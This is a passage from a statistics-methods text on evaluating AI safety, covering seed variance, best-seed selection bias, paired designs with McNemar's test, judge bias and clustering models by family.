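With seed 0, majority voting appears to do less damage than STaR, but the other two seeds reverse the order. The reversal concerns only the ratio, since STaR raised average accuracy more with every seed. The three seeds together don't justify concluding that STaR is less destructive, either. A significance test on the pooled problem counts from seeds 1 and 2 gives p = 0.0076, but Xu and colleagues do not rely on it because it treats the problems as independent evidence and the seeds as the only ones of interest. With the seed as the unit of analysis, the t interval from the constructed example puts the difference between the average ratios (majority vote minus STaR) between −0.4 and +1.4, a range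 that includes zero.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that shrink a model by storing each weight in 4 bits. Both methods need a small sample of text for calibration, and the seed determined which 128 passages they received. For each of five seeds, Singh gave both methods the same passages and tested the compressed models for accuracy. Across four models and two benchmarks, the better method changed with the seed in five of the eight comparisons.

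The count of five in eight overstates how unreliable single runs are, because a comparison counts as a reversal if just one of its five seeds gives a different order from the other four. If a single run picked the wrong method 18% of the time in every comparison, about five of the eight would show a reversal. That error rate is still high for someone choosing a method from one run. The order of the five-seed averages was more stable, holding in more than 95% of resamplings in six of the eight comparisons. Singh warns that this does not show that five seeds are enough, since resampling them reveals little about other seeds.

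### How selection exaggerates an effect

So far we have assumed that researchers report every run. If they choose which runs to report, the noise no longer averages out, and it pushes the published effect in one direction.

The simplest case is reporting only the best seed. If results are normally distributed across seeds with standard deviation σ, the best of 3 seeds is on average 0.85σ better than the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54σ better, and the best of 16 is 1.77σ better. In the constructed example, comparing B's best run (10%) with A's average (12%) doubles the estimated difference from one percentage point to two. Using the best seed for both methods cancels the bias only if they had the same number of tries and the same spread, and a new method usually gets more tries than the baseline.

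Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, give an unusually clear record of this effect, again outside safety. Given an image and three statements, their system picks the one true statement. They fine-tuned a model on training sets of four sizes, all with seed 42, and later repeated the four runs with three new seeds. The table gives the number of errors on the 1,000 test items.

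| Training examples | Seed 42 | Three fresh seeds | Mean of the fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49 | 39, 39, 41 | 39.7 |
| 2,348 | 39 | 43, 41, 37 | 40.3 |
| 2,600 | 35 | 38, 44, 40 | 40.7 |
| 3,000 | 40 | 38, 45, 39 | 40.7 |

With seed 42, errors seem to fall steadily as the training set grows to 2,600 examples, whereas the averages with the fresh seeds stay within one error of each other. The first step of the apparent trend, from 49 errors to 39, was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 1 to 20 fewer errors. But that interval came from resampling the test items, so it covered only variation due to the choice of items. With the fresh seeds, the same step changed the number of errors by +4, +2 and −4.

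The run with 35 errors was the best of the sixteen and became the team's official result, but three new runs with the same training-set size averaged 40.7 errors. Chance is enough to explain the gap. The sixteen results have a mean of 40.4 and a standard deviation of 3.4. If training-set size made no difference, the best of sixteen runs would on average fall about 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, at 34.4 errors.

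Choosing a sampling seed can inflate a finished model's score in the same way. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning benchmarks with sixteen fixed sampling seeds. Scores varied far more across seeds than between two runs of the same configuration, and in some cases a small model with a particular seed matched or beat a larger one. The researchers recommend reporting confidence intervals instead of peak scores.

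Even if nobody picks a seed and every study is honest and correctly analysed, publishing only significant differences exaggerates effects. Suppose the true difference and σ are both 1 point, σ is known, and each study has three seeds per arm. The standard error is 0.82 points, so a study finds a significant difference only if its estimate exceeds 1.6 points. About 23% of studies will do so, and all of them will overstate the effect, on average by a factor of 2.1. With 16 seeds per arm, 81% of studies reach significance, and their estimates are on average 12% too high.

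Xu and colleagues ran a small test of whether self-training makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and their results show how this could happen in safety research. A first version with 10 prompts suggested a drop of 10 points, which disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats then gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the second was significant. A team that had run only the second repeat could have reported a substantial loss of safety. Xu and colleagues concluded only that any change was smaller than about eleven points.

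### When training runs are expensive

Few laboratories can train sixteen models per arm for every comparison, but they often don't need to, because the number of seeds required depends on δ/σ and many safety effects are large. If the true difference is three times σ, a single seed per arm gives the wrong sign only 1.7% of the time.

Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-1*, describes one such effect in a very small Turkish chat model. An early version refused 34 of 64 requests that named chemical, biological or incendiary agents. After Teke added more varied refusal examples to the training data, the model refused all 64, and the result held across seeds. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested a safety method on six models under an automated jailbreak attack, with five seeds each. The gain was much larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was at most 4.8 points. Because these were generation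 seeds, the results show that the gain does not depend on lucky sampling, but they provide no evidence about retraining. Fine-tuning also had a large and stable effect in Hoque and Hossain's study, even though their scaling trend has been discredited. Their best system without fine-tuning made 62 errors, and all sixteen fine-tuned models made between 35 and 49.

But a researcher needs an estimate of σ to tell whether an effect is large compared with it, and a single run per arm can't provide one. Pilot runs can, though three runs of one configuration are too few, as the range of 3 to 400 seeds in the Greek example shows. Spreading the runs over several base models and pooling the variances works better, as long as the seed variance is similar across models. Three seeds on each of five base models give 5 × 2 = 10 degrees of freedom and a 95% interval for σ from 0.70 to 1.75 times the estimate.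 The whole constructed study has 30 combinations of base model and data set, which give 60 degrees of freedom and narrow the interval to 0.85 to 1.22 times the estimate. Three seeds per combination are therefore too few to compare A and B on any one base model, but pooled across all 30 combinations they are plenty for estimating the typical seed variance.

The pilot has to use the same outcome as the main study. In Teke's model, refusals stayed at 64 of 64 across seeds, but with three seeds of one recipe, the model failed to recall the user's name after a long story in 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's model reasoned in Greek with all three seeds, while its accuracy varied by 7.7 points. These contrasts arise partly because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to vary. A small σ on a benchmark where every model refuses almost everything is therefore weak evidence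 about σ on a harder one.

Extra seeds may also cost less than the main experiment. Xu and colleagues spent $282 of their $3,171 on repeating both methods with two more seeds. Generating answers cost far more than training, so they kept the cost down by testing the new models on 175 problems instead of 1,163. Averaging two training runs tested on 200 prompts each gives as much noise from the answers as one run tested on 400, but only half as much variance from training. When training costs little compared with testing, it is therefore better to do more runs with fewer prompts each, provided that the prompts still cover the topics of interest.

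A researcher who cannot do a second run can still report a result about one checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights. They can say, "This model, fine-tuned once on B's data, gave unsafe answers to 12% of the prompts," and can make that estimate more precise with repeated answers and more prompts. This is also the result that matters to a developer who is about to release those weights. But a single run does not support the claim that B's data produce safer models than A's, however many prompts the model answers.

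## Paired designs for comparing generators

More training runs give a more precise estimate of each generator's unsafe rate, but a comparison only requires a precise estimate of the difference between the two rates. A paired design measures both generators on the same units, such as the same prompts or the same base models, and analyses the difference on each unit. Effects shared by both measurements on a unit then cancel out, often without requiring extra resources.

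### The variance of a difference

Let a and b be the two measurements on a unit, and let u and v be their deviations from their long-run averages. The variance of b − a is the average of (v − u)², which expands to v² + u² − 2uv. The average of uv is the covariance, so

Var(b − a) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if the two measurements tend to be high on the same units. If both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the average difference over n independent units has variance

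2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

When each generator has its own separate units, ρ is zero. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a negative correlation increases it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this to benchmarks on which two models answer the same questions. He recommends subtracting the scores question by question and computing the standard error as s_d/√n, where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. This helps to the extent that the models agree on which questions are hard, and Miller expects even unrelated models to agree somewhat. His worked example understates the gain. For two scores with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, he gives the variance of the difference as 1/9, down from 1/6 without pairing. His formula actually gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, a reduction of a half instead of a third. With the corrected variance, detecting a three-point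 difference takes about 727 questions instead of the 969 he calculates.

### One base model at one seed

The researchers fine-tuned one base model in the constructed study once on A's data and once on B's, with one seed. The two resulting models gave these labels on the 400 prompts:

| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| A safe | 10 | 310 | 320 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

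The unsafe rate is 20% under A and 15% under B, so B minus A is −5 percentage points. If the researchers treat the two rates as coming from independent samples, the standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/400 + 0.15 × 0.85/400) = 2.7 points. The 95% interval is −5 ± 5.3 points, which includes zero.

In the paired analysis, the difference is −1 on 30 prompts, +1 on 10 and 0 on the other 360. Their variance is 40/400 − 0.05² = 0.0975, so the standard error is √(0.0975/400) = 1.6 points. The interval is −5 ± 3.1 points, which excludes zero. By Miller's sample-size formula, detecting a five-point difference with 80% power takes about 310 prompts with pairing and about 900 per model without it.

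The gain depends on how many prompts are unsafe under both. The same totals of 80 and 60 are compatible with very different overlaps:

| Unsafe under both | A only | B only | Correlation | Paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 0.84 | −5 ± 2.1 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.67 | −5 ± 3.1 |
| 12 | 68 | 48 | 0 | −5 ± 5.3 |
| 0 | 80 | 60 | −0.21 | −5 ± 5.8 |

With an overlap of 12, the labels are unrelated and pairing does not affect precision. With no overlap, the models fail on different prompts, which could happen if A's data covered fraud but not weapons and B's data covered weapons but not fraud. Separate prompts for each model would then have given a more precise comparison. But once both models have answered the same prompts, the paired formula is correct, because the unpaired formula omits the covariance between their labels.

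McNemar's test checks whether the prompts on which the labels differ favor one model by more than chance would explain. If the two models were equally safe, each of these 40 prompts would be as likely to be unsafe only under A as only under B, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of ten or fewer heads in 40 tosses is 0.0011, and doubling this to cover both directions gives an exact p-value of 0.002. The test leaves out the 360 prompts with matching labels because they don't show which model is safer, although they still affect the size of the difference. Chandrahas's library uses the exact version only when fewer than 25 prompts differ, and its approximation for larger numbers would give 0.003 here.

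This settles the question for these two checkpoints on prompts of this kind, but it doesn't show whether B's data are safer than A's, because there was only one training run on each data set. If the standard deviation between seeds were 3 points, as in the earlier hypothetical procedure, two runs on the same data would have true rates at least 5 points apart 24% of the time.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

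If each model answers every prompt K times, Miller's method is to average the K labels into one score per prompt and model, subtract, and compute the standard error from the 400 differences. The variance of the average difference is

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

where ω² is the variance of the true difference across prompts, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single answer to a given prompt.

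Pairing and repetition remove different kinds of noise, as the earlier benchmark with 300 easy and 100 hard prompts illustrates. Suppose two models have exactly the same probability of an unsafe answer on every prompt, 0.05 on the easy ones and 0.65 on the hard ones. The standard error of the difference between their rates is then:

| Analysis | 1 answer per prompt | 10 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
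| Unpaired | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Paired | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |

Pairing removes the variation between prompts but leaves the random variation in the answers. Repetition reduces only that random variation. Real models differ somewhat in which prompts are hard for them, so ω² is above zero and the gain from extra answers levels off sooner.

Prompts that share a template or source text are not independent. Miller's clustered formula adds the paired differences within each prompt family before squaring them. How much this widens an interval depends on how strongly the differences themselves are correlated within a family, which is covered in the section on clustering.

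Later tools have mostly made these methods easier to use. Chandrahas's library includes a paired permutation test, which repeatedly flips the sign of each prompt's difference at random and counts how often the resulting average is as large as the observed one. It also includes a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters and a correction to p-values for studies that compare many pairs of models. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept all five attempts at a task together when they resampled tasks in *2D-FET-Bench*, a benchmark for transistor layout design.

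No tool can pair results that are available only as totals. Chandrahas reanalysed the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. He had no question-level results, so he had to compare the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 comparisons, and he expects that a paired analysis could only lower that number. Researchers who cannot publish every label can follow Miller's suggestion and report the correlation between the two models' scores along with the standard errors. The paired standard error then follows from

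SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

### What can be matched

Prompts and base models vary within the constructed study, so matching them lets the researchers cancel that variation by taking differences. Keeping the decoding settings and the judge the same throughout prevents a systematic difference between the two sides, but does not cancel any random variation.

| What to match | How | What could go wrong otherwise |
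|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Both models answer the same prompts in the same format | One generator gets the easier prompts |
| Base model | Both data sets go to the same saved weights | One generator gets the safer base models |
| Training budget | Equal data, training steps and attempts at tuning | More training looks like better data |
| Decoding settings | Same temperature, length limit and number of answers | The two rates measure different events |
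| Judge | Same model version, instructions and definition of "unsafe" | A stricter judge looks like a less safe generator |
| Judging date | Judge both sets of responses together, in random order | A silent update to the judge looks like a difference |

The judging date matters most when the judge is a hosted model that its provider may change without renaming. If the researchers judged A's models in spring and add B's in autumn, the simplest remedy is to save all the responses and rejudge both sets together.

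Training budgets often cannot match in every respect. If generator B produces longer examples than generator A, matching the number of examples gives B's models more text, while matching the amount of text gives them fewer examples. The first approach compares the generators per example and the second compares them per token, so the researcher has to decide which difference to estimate.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. He considers true-or-false questions on which a model's probabilities of answering correctly at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score also changes, from 2/3 to 3/4. Researchers should therefore compare models at the same temperature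 and choose the one at which they want to know how the models behave.

Researchers should not match on anything that the generator affects. If generator B's data make models give shorter and safer answers, comparing only answers of equal length would remove part of the effect under study.

### Why a shared seed rarely makes a pair

In the constructed study, sharing seed 1 does not justify treating a run on A's data and a run on B's data as a pair. A seed only fixes a sequence of numbers, and their effect depends on the data. The same shuffle may put example 7,312 first in both runs, but that example is a different text in each data set. There is therefore no reason to expect a lucky order for one data set to be lucky for the other.

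The base model discussed in the previous section had unsafe rates of 11%, 13% and 12% on A's data and 12%, 10% and 11% on B's. If these are seeds 1, 2 and 3 in order, the paired differences are +1, −3 and −1, and the interval for B minus A is −1 ± 5.0 points, compared with −1 ± 2.3 for the unpaired analysis. If the seed numbers of B's first two runs were swapped, all three differences would be −1 and the paired interval would have zero width. Because the seed numbers are only labels, neither paired interval's width is evidence about the models.

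*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends giving both methods the same seeds and data splits, and advises pairing when in doubt, on the grounds that a useless pair does no harm. That is nearly true with many runs, but with three runs per method, pairing leaves 2 degrees of freedom instead of 4, which raises the t multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30. The paired interval is then shorter on average only if the correlation between paired scores is above roughly 0.55. With 15 pairs, a correlation of 0.1 is enough.

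A shared seed does create a real pair when the same random choice has the same meaning on both sides. In Singh's comparison of compression methods, described earlier, for example, each seed selected the same calibration passages for both methods. A and B would also be paired if the seed selected which instructions from a common list they both answered. With LoRA, a shared seed also gives both copies of a base model the same starting values for the added weights. This may not help much, since Chang and colleagues found no detectable effect of sharing only the starting weights in pretraining.

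Simulations offer clearer cases because the seed can fix the events that both conditions face. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies in a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The two versions' outcomes correlated at 0.68 to 0.99 across seeds. Under one training objective, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the runs as independent gave −0.097 to +0.018. Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes and that the seed largely determines which one. The seed may not have this effect when models are fine-tuned on two different data sets.

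Evaluators can also use the same random numbers to select tokens from each language model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) does this with a sampler that adds a random number to each possible token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two models that assign similar probabilities then usually pick the same token. Sharing the random numbers doesn't change either model's own distribution of answers, so the expected difference between their benchmark scores stays the same. Across three benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions as independent sampling.

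The method assumes that the models share a token vocabulary, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it to help most with similar models, such as fine-tuned versions of one base model. Their proofs of lower variance cover single-token answers. In longer answers, the two texts may diverge after one different token, and the shared random numbers then apply to different choices. The constructed study could use this method to reduce noise in the answers, but not noise from training.

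### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every base model receives both generators' data, whereas in a nested design each generator has its own base models. The constructed study is crossed, so an unusually unsafe base model raises both generators' rates and has little effect on the difference between them.

Suppose unsafe rates vary between base models with a standard deviation of 8 points on each data set, and the two rates for a base model have a correlation of 0.9. With 15 base models that each receive both data sets, the standard error of the average difference is √(2 × 64 × 0.1/15) = 0.9 points. If A had 15 base models and B had 15 others, it would be √(2 × 64/15) = 2.9 points. The nested design would need 150 base models per generator to match the crossed one. (These calculations treat the base models as independent, which models from one family may not be.)

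With a crossed design, researchers can also see whether the generator's effect varies between base models. If B's data make Llama models safer and Qwen models less safe, a crossed study can show this because it measures the difference between generators on every base model. In a nested study, researchers cannot distinguish this pattern from ordinary differences between base models.

Which factors can be crossed depends on the generator's role:

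| What the generator does | Crossed with both generators | Belongs to one generator only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the benchmark | Prompts | Its answers |
| Writes training data | Prompts and base models | Its data sets and the training runs on them |
| Writes test prompts | Target models | Its prompts |

In the last row, A and B write test prompts. Their prompts are separate samples even if every target model answers both sets, so pairing cannot remove the variation between prompts.

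Training runs are nested in the constructed study too, so the researchers should average the three runs of each base model on each data set before subtracting. This gives 15 differences, one per base model, instead of 45 differences between runs paired by seed number.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

These differences are uncertain because the study has a limited number of models and a limited number of prompts. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a method that covers both sources at once. They pretrained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times with different seeds. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data at hand. Their Multi-Bootstrap draws both seeds and test items:

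1. Arrange the scores in a table for each of the two procedures, with a row for every pretraining seed and a column for every test item. If a pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, average them first.
2. Draw as many seeds as there are rows, with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw as many test items as there are columns in the same way.
4. Average the scores over the drawn seeds and items for each procedure, and subtract.
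5. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000). The middle 95% of the differences can serve as a confidence interval, and the share with the wrong sign is a one-sided p-value.

In a paired study, both procedures start from the same pretrained models, and each draw uses the same seeds and items for both. An unpaired study also uses the same items for both procedures but draws seeds separately for each.

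Sellam and colleagues used the method to test whether extra pretraining on text with swapped gender pronouns reduces gender bias. Their bias score measured how closely a system's pronoun errors followed the actual share of women and men in 60 occupations. The score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 after the extra training, so the ranges overlapped. But each new model came from one of the originals, and most scored lower than their own original. The average fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a paired p-value of 0.001.

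Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 models from scratch on the altered text, but these models could not be paired with the others. Their average score was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models with extra training only, and the p-value was 0.132. Comparing this p-value with the earlier one does not measure the benefit of pairing, because the difference in scores was also much smaller here. The p-value fell to 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and to 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds. An analyst who resampled only the seeds, treating the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, would have reported a clear improvement.

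In the constructed study, the rows would be the 15 base models and the columns would be the 400 prompts. Each cell would hold B's average label over three runs minus A's. The method assumes that the rows are independent and reasonably numerous, but the base models come from five families and may be neither independent nor numerous enough.

### Matched scenarios in AURA-Eval

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) pairs scenarios instead of generators. In this benchmark, an agent receives the record of a partly completed task and must give its next step. Many scenarios come in two versions with the same user goal. In one, the agent can safely do what the user asked. In the other, carrying out the request would itself cause harm, so the agent has to step in, for example by refusing or proposing an alternative.

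All 20 models acted unsafely more often when no safe way to fulfil the request existed. The leading models had unsafe rates of 27% to 40% without a safe path and 5% to 7% with one. The full benchmark of 1,249 items behind these rates includes unpaired scenarios, which could differ in topic or difficulty. Shang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 408 explicitly matched pairs. Every model again acted unsafely more often without a safe path, and every 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, so the mix of scenarios cannot explain the difference.

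The 408 pairs are not independent, because all the items derive from 157 source records of agents at work, which Shang and colleagues call seeds (unrelated to random-number seeds). To calculate the intervals, they resampled whole source records with all their variants. Treating the pairs as independent would have overstated the precision.

These results concern the effect of a safe path on each model separately. To compare two models, the researcher would subtract one model's difference from the other's on each pair, then resample the source records as before. Two separate intervals that both exclude zero do not show which model reacts more strongly.

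### Judge bias and missing responses

Pairing does not correct for a judge whose error rates differ between the two models, and it can make the error look more certain. Suppose the models trained on A's and B's data give unsafe answers to the same 80 prompts, but the judge misses 20 of the unsafe answers from B's model. The judge reports 60 prompts as unsafe under both, 20 under A only and none under B only. The paired interval is −5 ± 2.1 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of two in a million, even though the models are equally safe.

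One possible cause is that the judge grades outputs from its own model family more highly. *LLM judges on trial*, a post on automated grading by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that some studies have found this bias. In the constructed study, the risk would arise if B and the judge came from the same developer and models trained on B's data picked up B's style.

The institute proposes a regression that estimates model quality and judge biases together. *Skewed Score* (2025) develops the method and shows how to include a term for self-preference. Its examples use only simulated data, so they don't show how large the bias is in real judges. The researcher also needs judges from at least two families, because with a single judge they can't tell whether B is safer or the judge favours it.

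Shang and colleagues used a panel of three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also made some of the models under test. To test for the bias, they replaced the judge from the same company with one from DeepSeek for each of four such models, and judged the responses again. The share of safe actions changed by at most 2.0 points, and every 95% interval for the change included zero. A 2.0-point change is small compared with the 12.9-point gap between the closest leading and open-weight models, but it would matter for a five-point difference like the one between A and B. A majority vote of three also reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, so a study with a single judge cannot rely on this result.

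Missing labels cause a different problem, because each pair needs two. Suppose the model trained on B's data gives 60 unsafe and 320 safe responses, while the other 20 (5%) reach the length limit before the judge can label them. Dropping those 20 prompts preserves the pairing but biases the result if long answers are more often unsafe. B's unsafe rate is 15%, five points below A's, if the researchers count all 20 as safe, but it is 20%, the same as A's, if they count them all as unsafe. They should report both results.

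Published studies handle missing labels in different ways. Shang and colleagues excluded responses from their main results when the judges reached no majority. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two simulated servers, with 12 matched environment seeds in each condition. They counted invalid or refused outputs as decisions to wait, which kept every pair complete. These were at most 3.0% of outputs in the original experiments' main comparisons. Waiting has a natural meaning in that simulation, but a cut-off answer on a safety benchmark could be either safe or unsafe. The researchers in the constructed study should therefore choose their rule for missing labels before they see which generator it favours.

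## When models of one family should count as one cluster

After averaging the three runs and subtracting, the constructed study has 15 differences, one per base model. If the three models in each family respond to the two data sets in much the same way, these differences contain less information than 15 independent ones would, perhaps little more than five would. The analysis should then treat each family as a cluster, which is a group of observations that the researcher resamples or sums together because they may be correlated.

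### What a model family is

Common ancestry is a better criterion for grouping models than the developer's name, which many papers use. Two models belong to one family if their training started from the same pretrained weights, or if one developer pretrained both with essentially the same data and procedure. The second condition covers models of different sizes in one release, which share a recipe but no weights.

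This definition doesn't always produce separate groups. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the output of DeepSeek's R1 model. The distilled model is related to Llama through its weights and to DeepSeek's models through its training data, but Llama and DeepSeek's models are not related to each other. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the distilled model under DeepSeek in one part of the study and uses it as a Llama variant in another.

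A cluster analysis has to put each model in exactly one group, so the criteria for grouping need an order of priority. Shared weights are the natural first criterion, since Chang and colleagues found that copies of one pretraining run fail on nearly the same jailbreak prompts.

| Hard case | Example | By developer's name | By ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model with another developer's teacher | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek | Llama, with DeepSeek as a second ancestor |
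| Two developers' fine-tunes of one open base model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu 3 | Two families | One family |
| Successive versions with new pretraining | Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL | One family | One if the recipe largely carried over, otherwise two |

Successive versions of a model are the hardest case because developers rarely publish how much of the earlier training recipe they reused. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) puts Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL in separate families but InternVL2 and InternVL3 in the same one, even though the two InternVL models scored 77.5% and 60.6% on the same benchmark. A sensible default is to count successive versions as one cluster, since developers usually build on their earlier data and methods, and then to repeat the analysis with the versions separated as a check. Researchers should choose the main grouping before they see which one gives the narrower confidence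 interval.

### Model families and prompt families

In many papers from 2026, the "family" in a clustered interval is a prompt family, a group of benchmark prompts written from one source text or template. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well five models protect renters from scams. Its 300 conversations come from 20 scenario families, each a fictional rental setting with 15 variants. Its "family-cluster bootstrap" draws 20 scenario families with replacement and keeps all the variants of each.

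That is the right method for predicting how a given model would handle other rental scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96.3% of the scam conversations, with a 95% interval of 92.5% to 99.2%. But every draw contains the same five models, two from OpenAI, so the interval does not include variation between models or model families. *New Evidence, Same Choice*, another 2026 benchmark paper, resamples 144 families of related questions and warns that it does not measure variation across checkpoints.

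Readers can usually tell whether a study grouped models or prompts by comparing the number of groups with the number of models. For example, a study of five models cannot have resampled 20 model families. Both groupings can occur in the same study, because every model usually answers every prompt. A claim about new models and new prompts has to account for both groupings.

### The argument for clustering by family

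The case for treating the model family as the independent unit has three premises:

1. The claim reaches beyond the tested models.
2. The tested families stand for others that the researchers did not test.
3. Members of one family respond alike to the generator.

To see why the conclusion follows, write the difference for base model m in family k as

d_km = δ + f_k + g_km + noise

where δ is the average effect of switching from A's data to B's, f_k is the family's departure from that average, and g_km is the base model's departure from its family. A fourth Llama model would help to average out g but would have the same f as the other three. Only more families average out f, whose variance is the F in the earlier formula.

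How far the conclusion holds therefore depends on the size of F. Clustering by family changes almost nothing if F is tiny, but if F is large compared with the other terms, the study effectively has five observations.

The first premise is for the researchers to decide. If they write "B's data make models safer", their claim includes untested families.

### Sampling and assignment

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the decision to cluster depends on whether the population of interest contains clusters that are missing from the sample, and whether treatment was assigned by cluster. If researchers draw individuals at random from the whole population and assign treatment to each one separately, they have no reason to cluster, even if outcomes within a group are correlated, which is the usual reason for clustering.

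Abadie and colleagues' main example uses census data on 2.6 million people in 52 clusters: the 50 US states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. In a regression of log earnings on college attendance, clustering by state raises the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0269. But the data include every state, so the clustered standard error allows for unseen states that do not exist. Their proposed formula for such cases gives 0.0035, which is still above the ordinary standard error, partly because college attendance differs between states.

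A simulation in the 2017 version of Abadie and colleagues' paper shows why the data cannot determine whether to cluster. The simulated population has ten million individuals in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the rest, so the true average effect is zero. In repeated random samples of 1% of the individuals, ordinary 95% intervals contained zero 95% of the time, while clustered intervals were far wider and always contained it.

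If those 100 clusters were instead a random draw from 1,000, the clustered intervals would be correct and the ordinary ones would be too narrow. The sample would look the same in both cases. The two standard errors have different estimands, and the researcher has to know which estimand the study is about.

In the constructed study, sampling is the reason to cluster by family, because the researchers chose five families, took three base models from each, and want to make a claim that covers other families. Assignment gives no further reason, because every base model receives both data sets. If the researchers had instead given A's data to some families and B's to the rest, assignment would require clustering by family even if the study included every existing family.

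The extra variance from sampling clusters is proportional to

(1 − q) × Σ n_k² (τ_k − τ)²

where q is the share of all clusters that are in the sample, n_k is the size of cluster k, τ_k is the treatment effect in that cluster and τ is the overall effect. This term disappears if the sample includes every cluster, or if the effect is the same in all of them. These two conditions correspond to the failure of the second and third premises. The data contain information about how much the effects differ, but none about q.

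### Why nonrandom selection does not rescue the narrow interval

One objection is that nobody chooses model families at random. The researchers probably picked five with public weights and models that run on their hardware, so there was no random sampling for a clustered interval to describe.

The objection is correct about the selection, but it does not justify treating the 15 base models as independent. That would assume that the researchers drew each model separately from all the models the claim covers, which is even less plausible than a random draw of families, since they deliberately took three models from each family. They could treat the five families as fixed, but the result would then apply only to those families. To generalize beyond them, they have to assume that the five families resemble a random draw from the wider group. The clustered interval shows how much uncertainty remains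 under that assumption.

Clustering does not correct a biased selection of models. If the study includes only open-weight families, and these respond more strongly to B's data than closed ones do, the estimate will be too high for models in general. The researchers can limit the claim to open-weight models or include a wider range of families.

The objection is more serious if it points out that few developers pretrain their own models, so five families may be a large share of the total. If there were 20 relevant families, q would be 5/20, or 0.25. The variance between families would then contribute a quarter less, and the standard error would fall by at most 13%. This reduction applies only to claims about families that already exist. If the claim also covers the many families that developers will release later, q is close to zero.

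### Evidence that families behave alike

Experiments can test only the third premise. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one hosted by Hugging Face and one by Stanford's HELM project. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They then used a regression to relate this agreement to what the models had in common.

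| | Hugging Face (349 models) | HELM (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of sharing a company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of sharing an architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row adds up the regression's separate terms for accuracy. On HELM, accuracy had about six times the effect of a shared company, and strong models from different companies made many of the same mistakes. In a third data set, in which 20 models rated job applicants, the effect of a shared company was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

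Models with different family labels can also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. A researcher who finds such a pair should treat the two models as one family until there is a better explanation for their agreement.

Bugaud compared 17 vision-language models from eight families. Across 20,001 questions about images, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 for pairs in the same family and 0.53 for pairs from different families. This is evidence of a family effect, but only 15 of the 136 pairs were in the same family, and ten of those were pairs of Qwen2.5-VL models. Three of the Qwen models were fine-tuned versions of one 7B model, and the two Molmo entries were the same model with different prompts.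 Near-copies like these probably account for part of the difference in correlation.

Bugaud also reports an effective dimension of 2.86 and concludes that the 17 models have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. The measure can be written as

effective dimension = n² / Σ r_ij²

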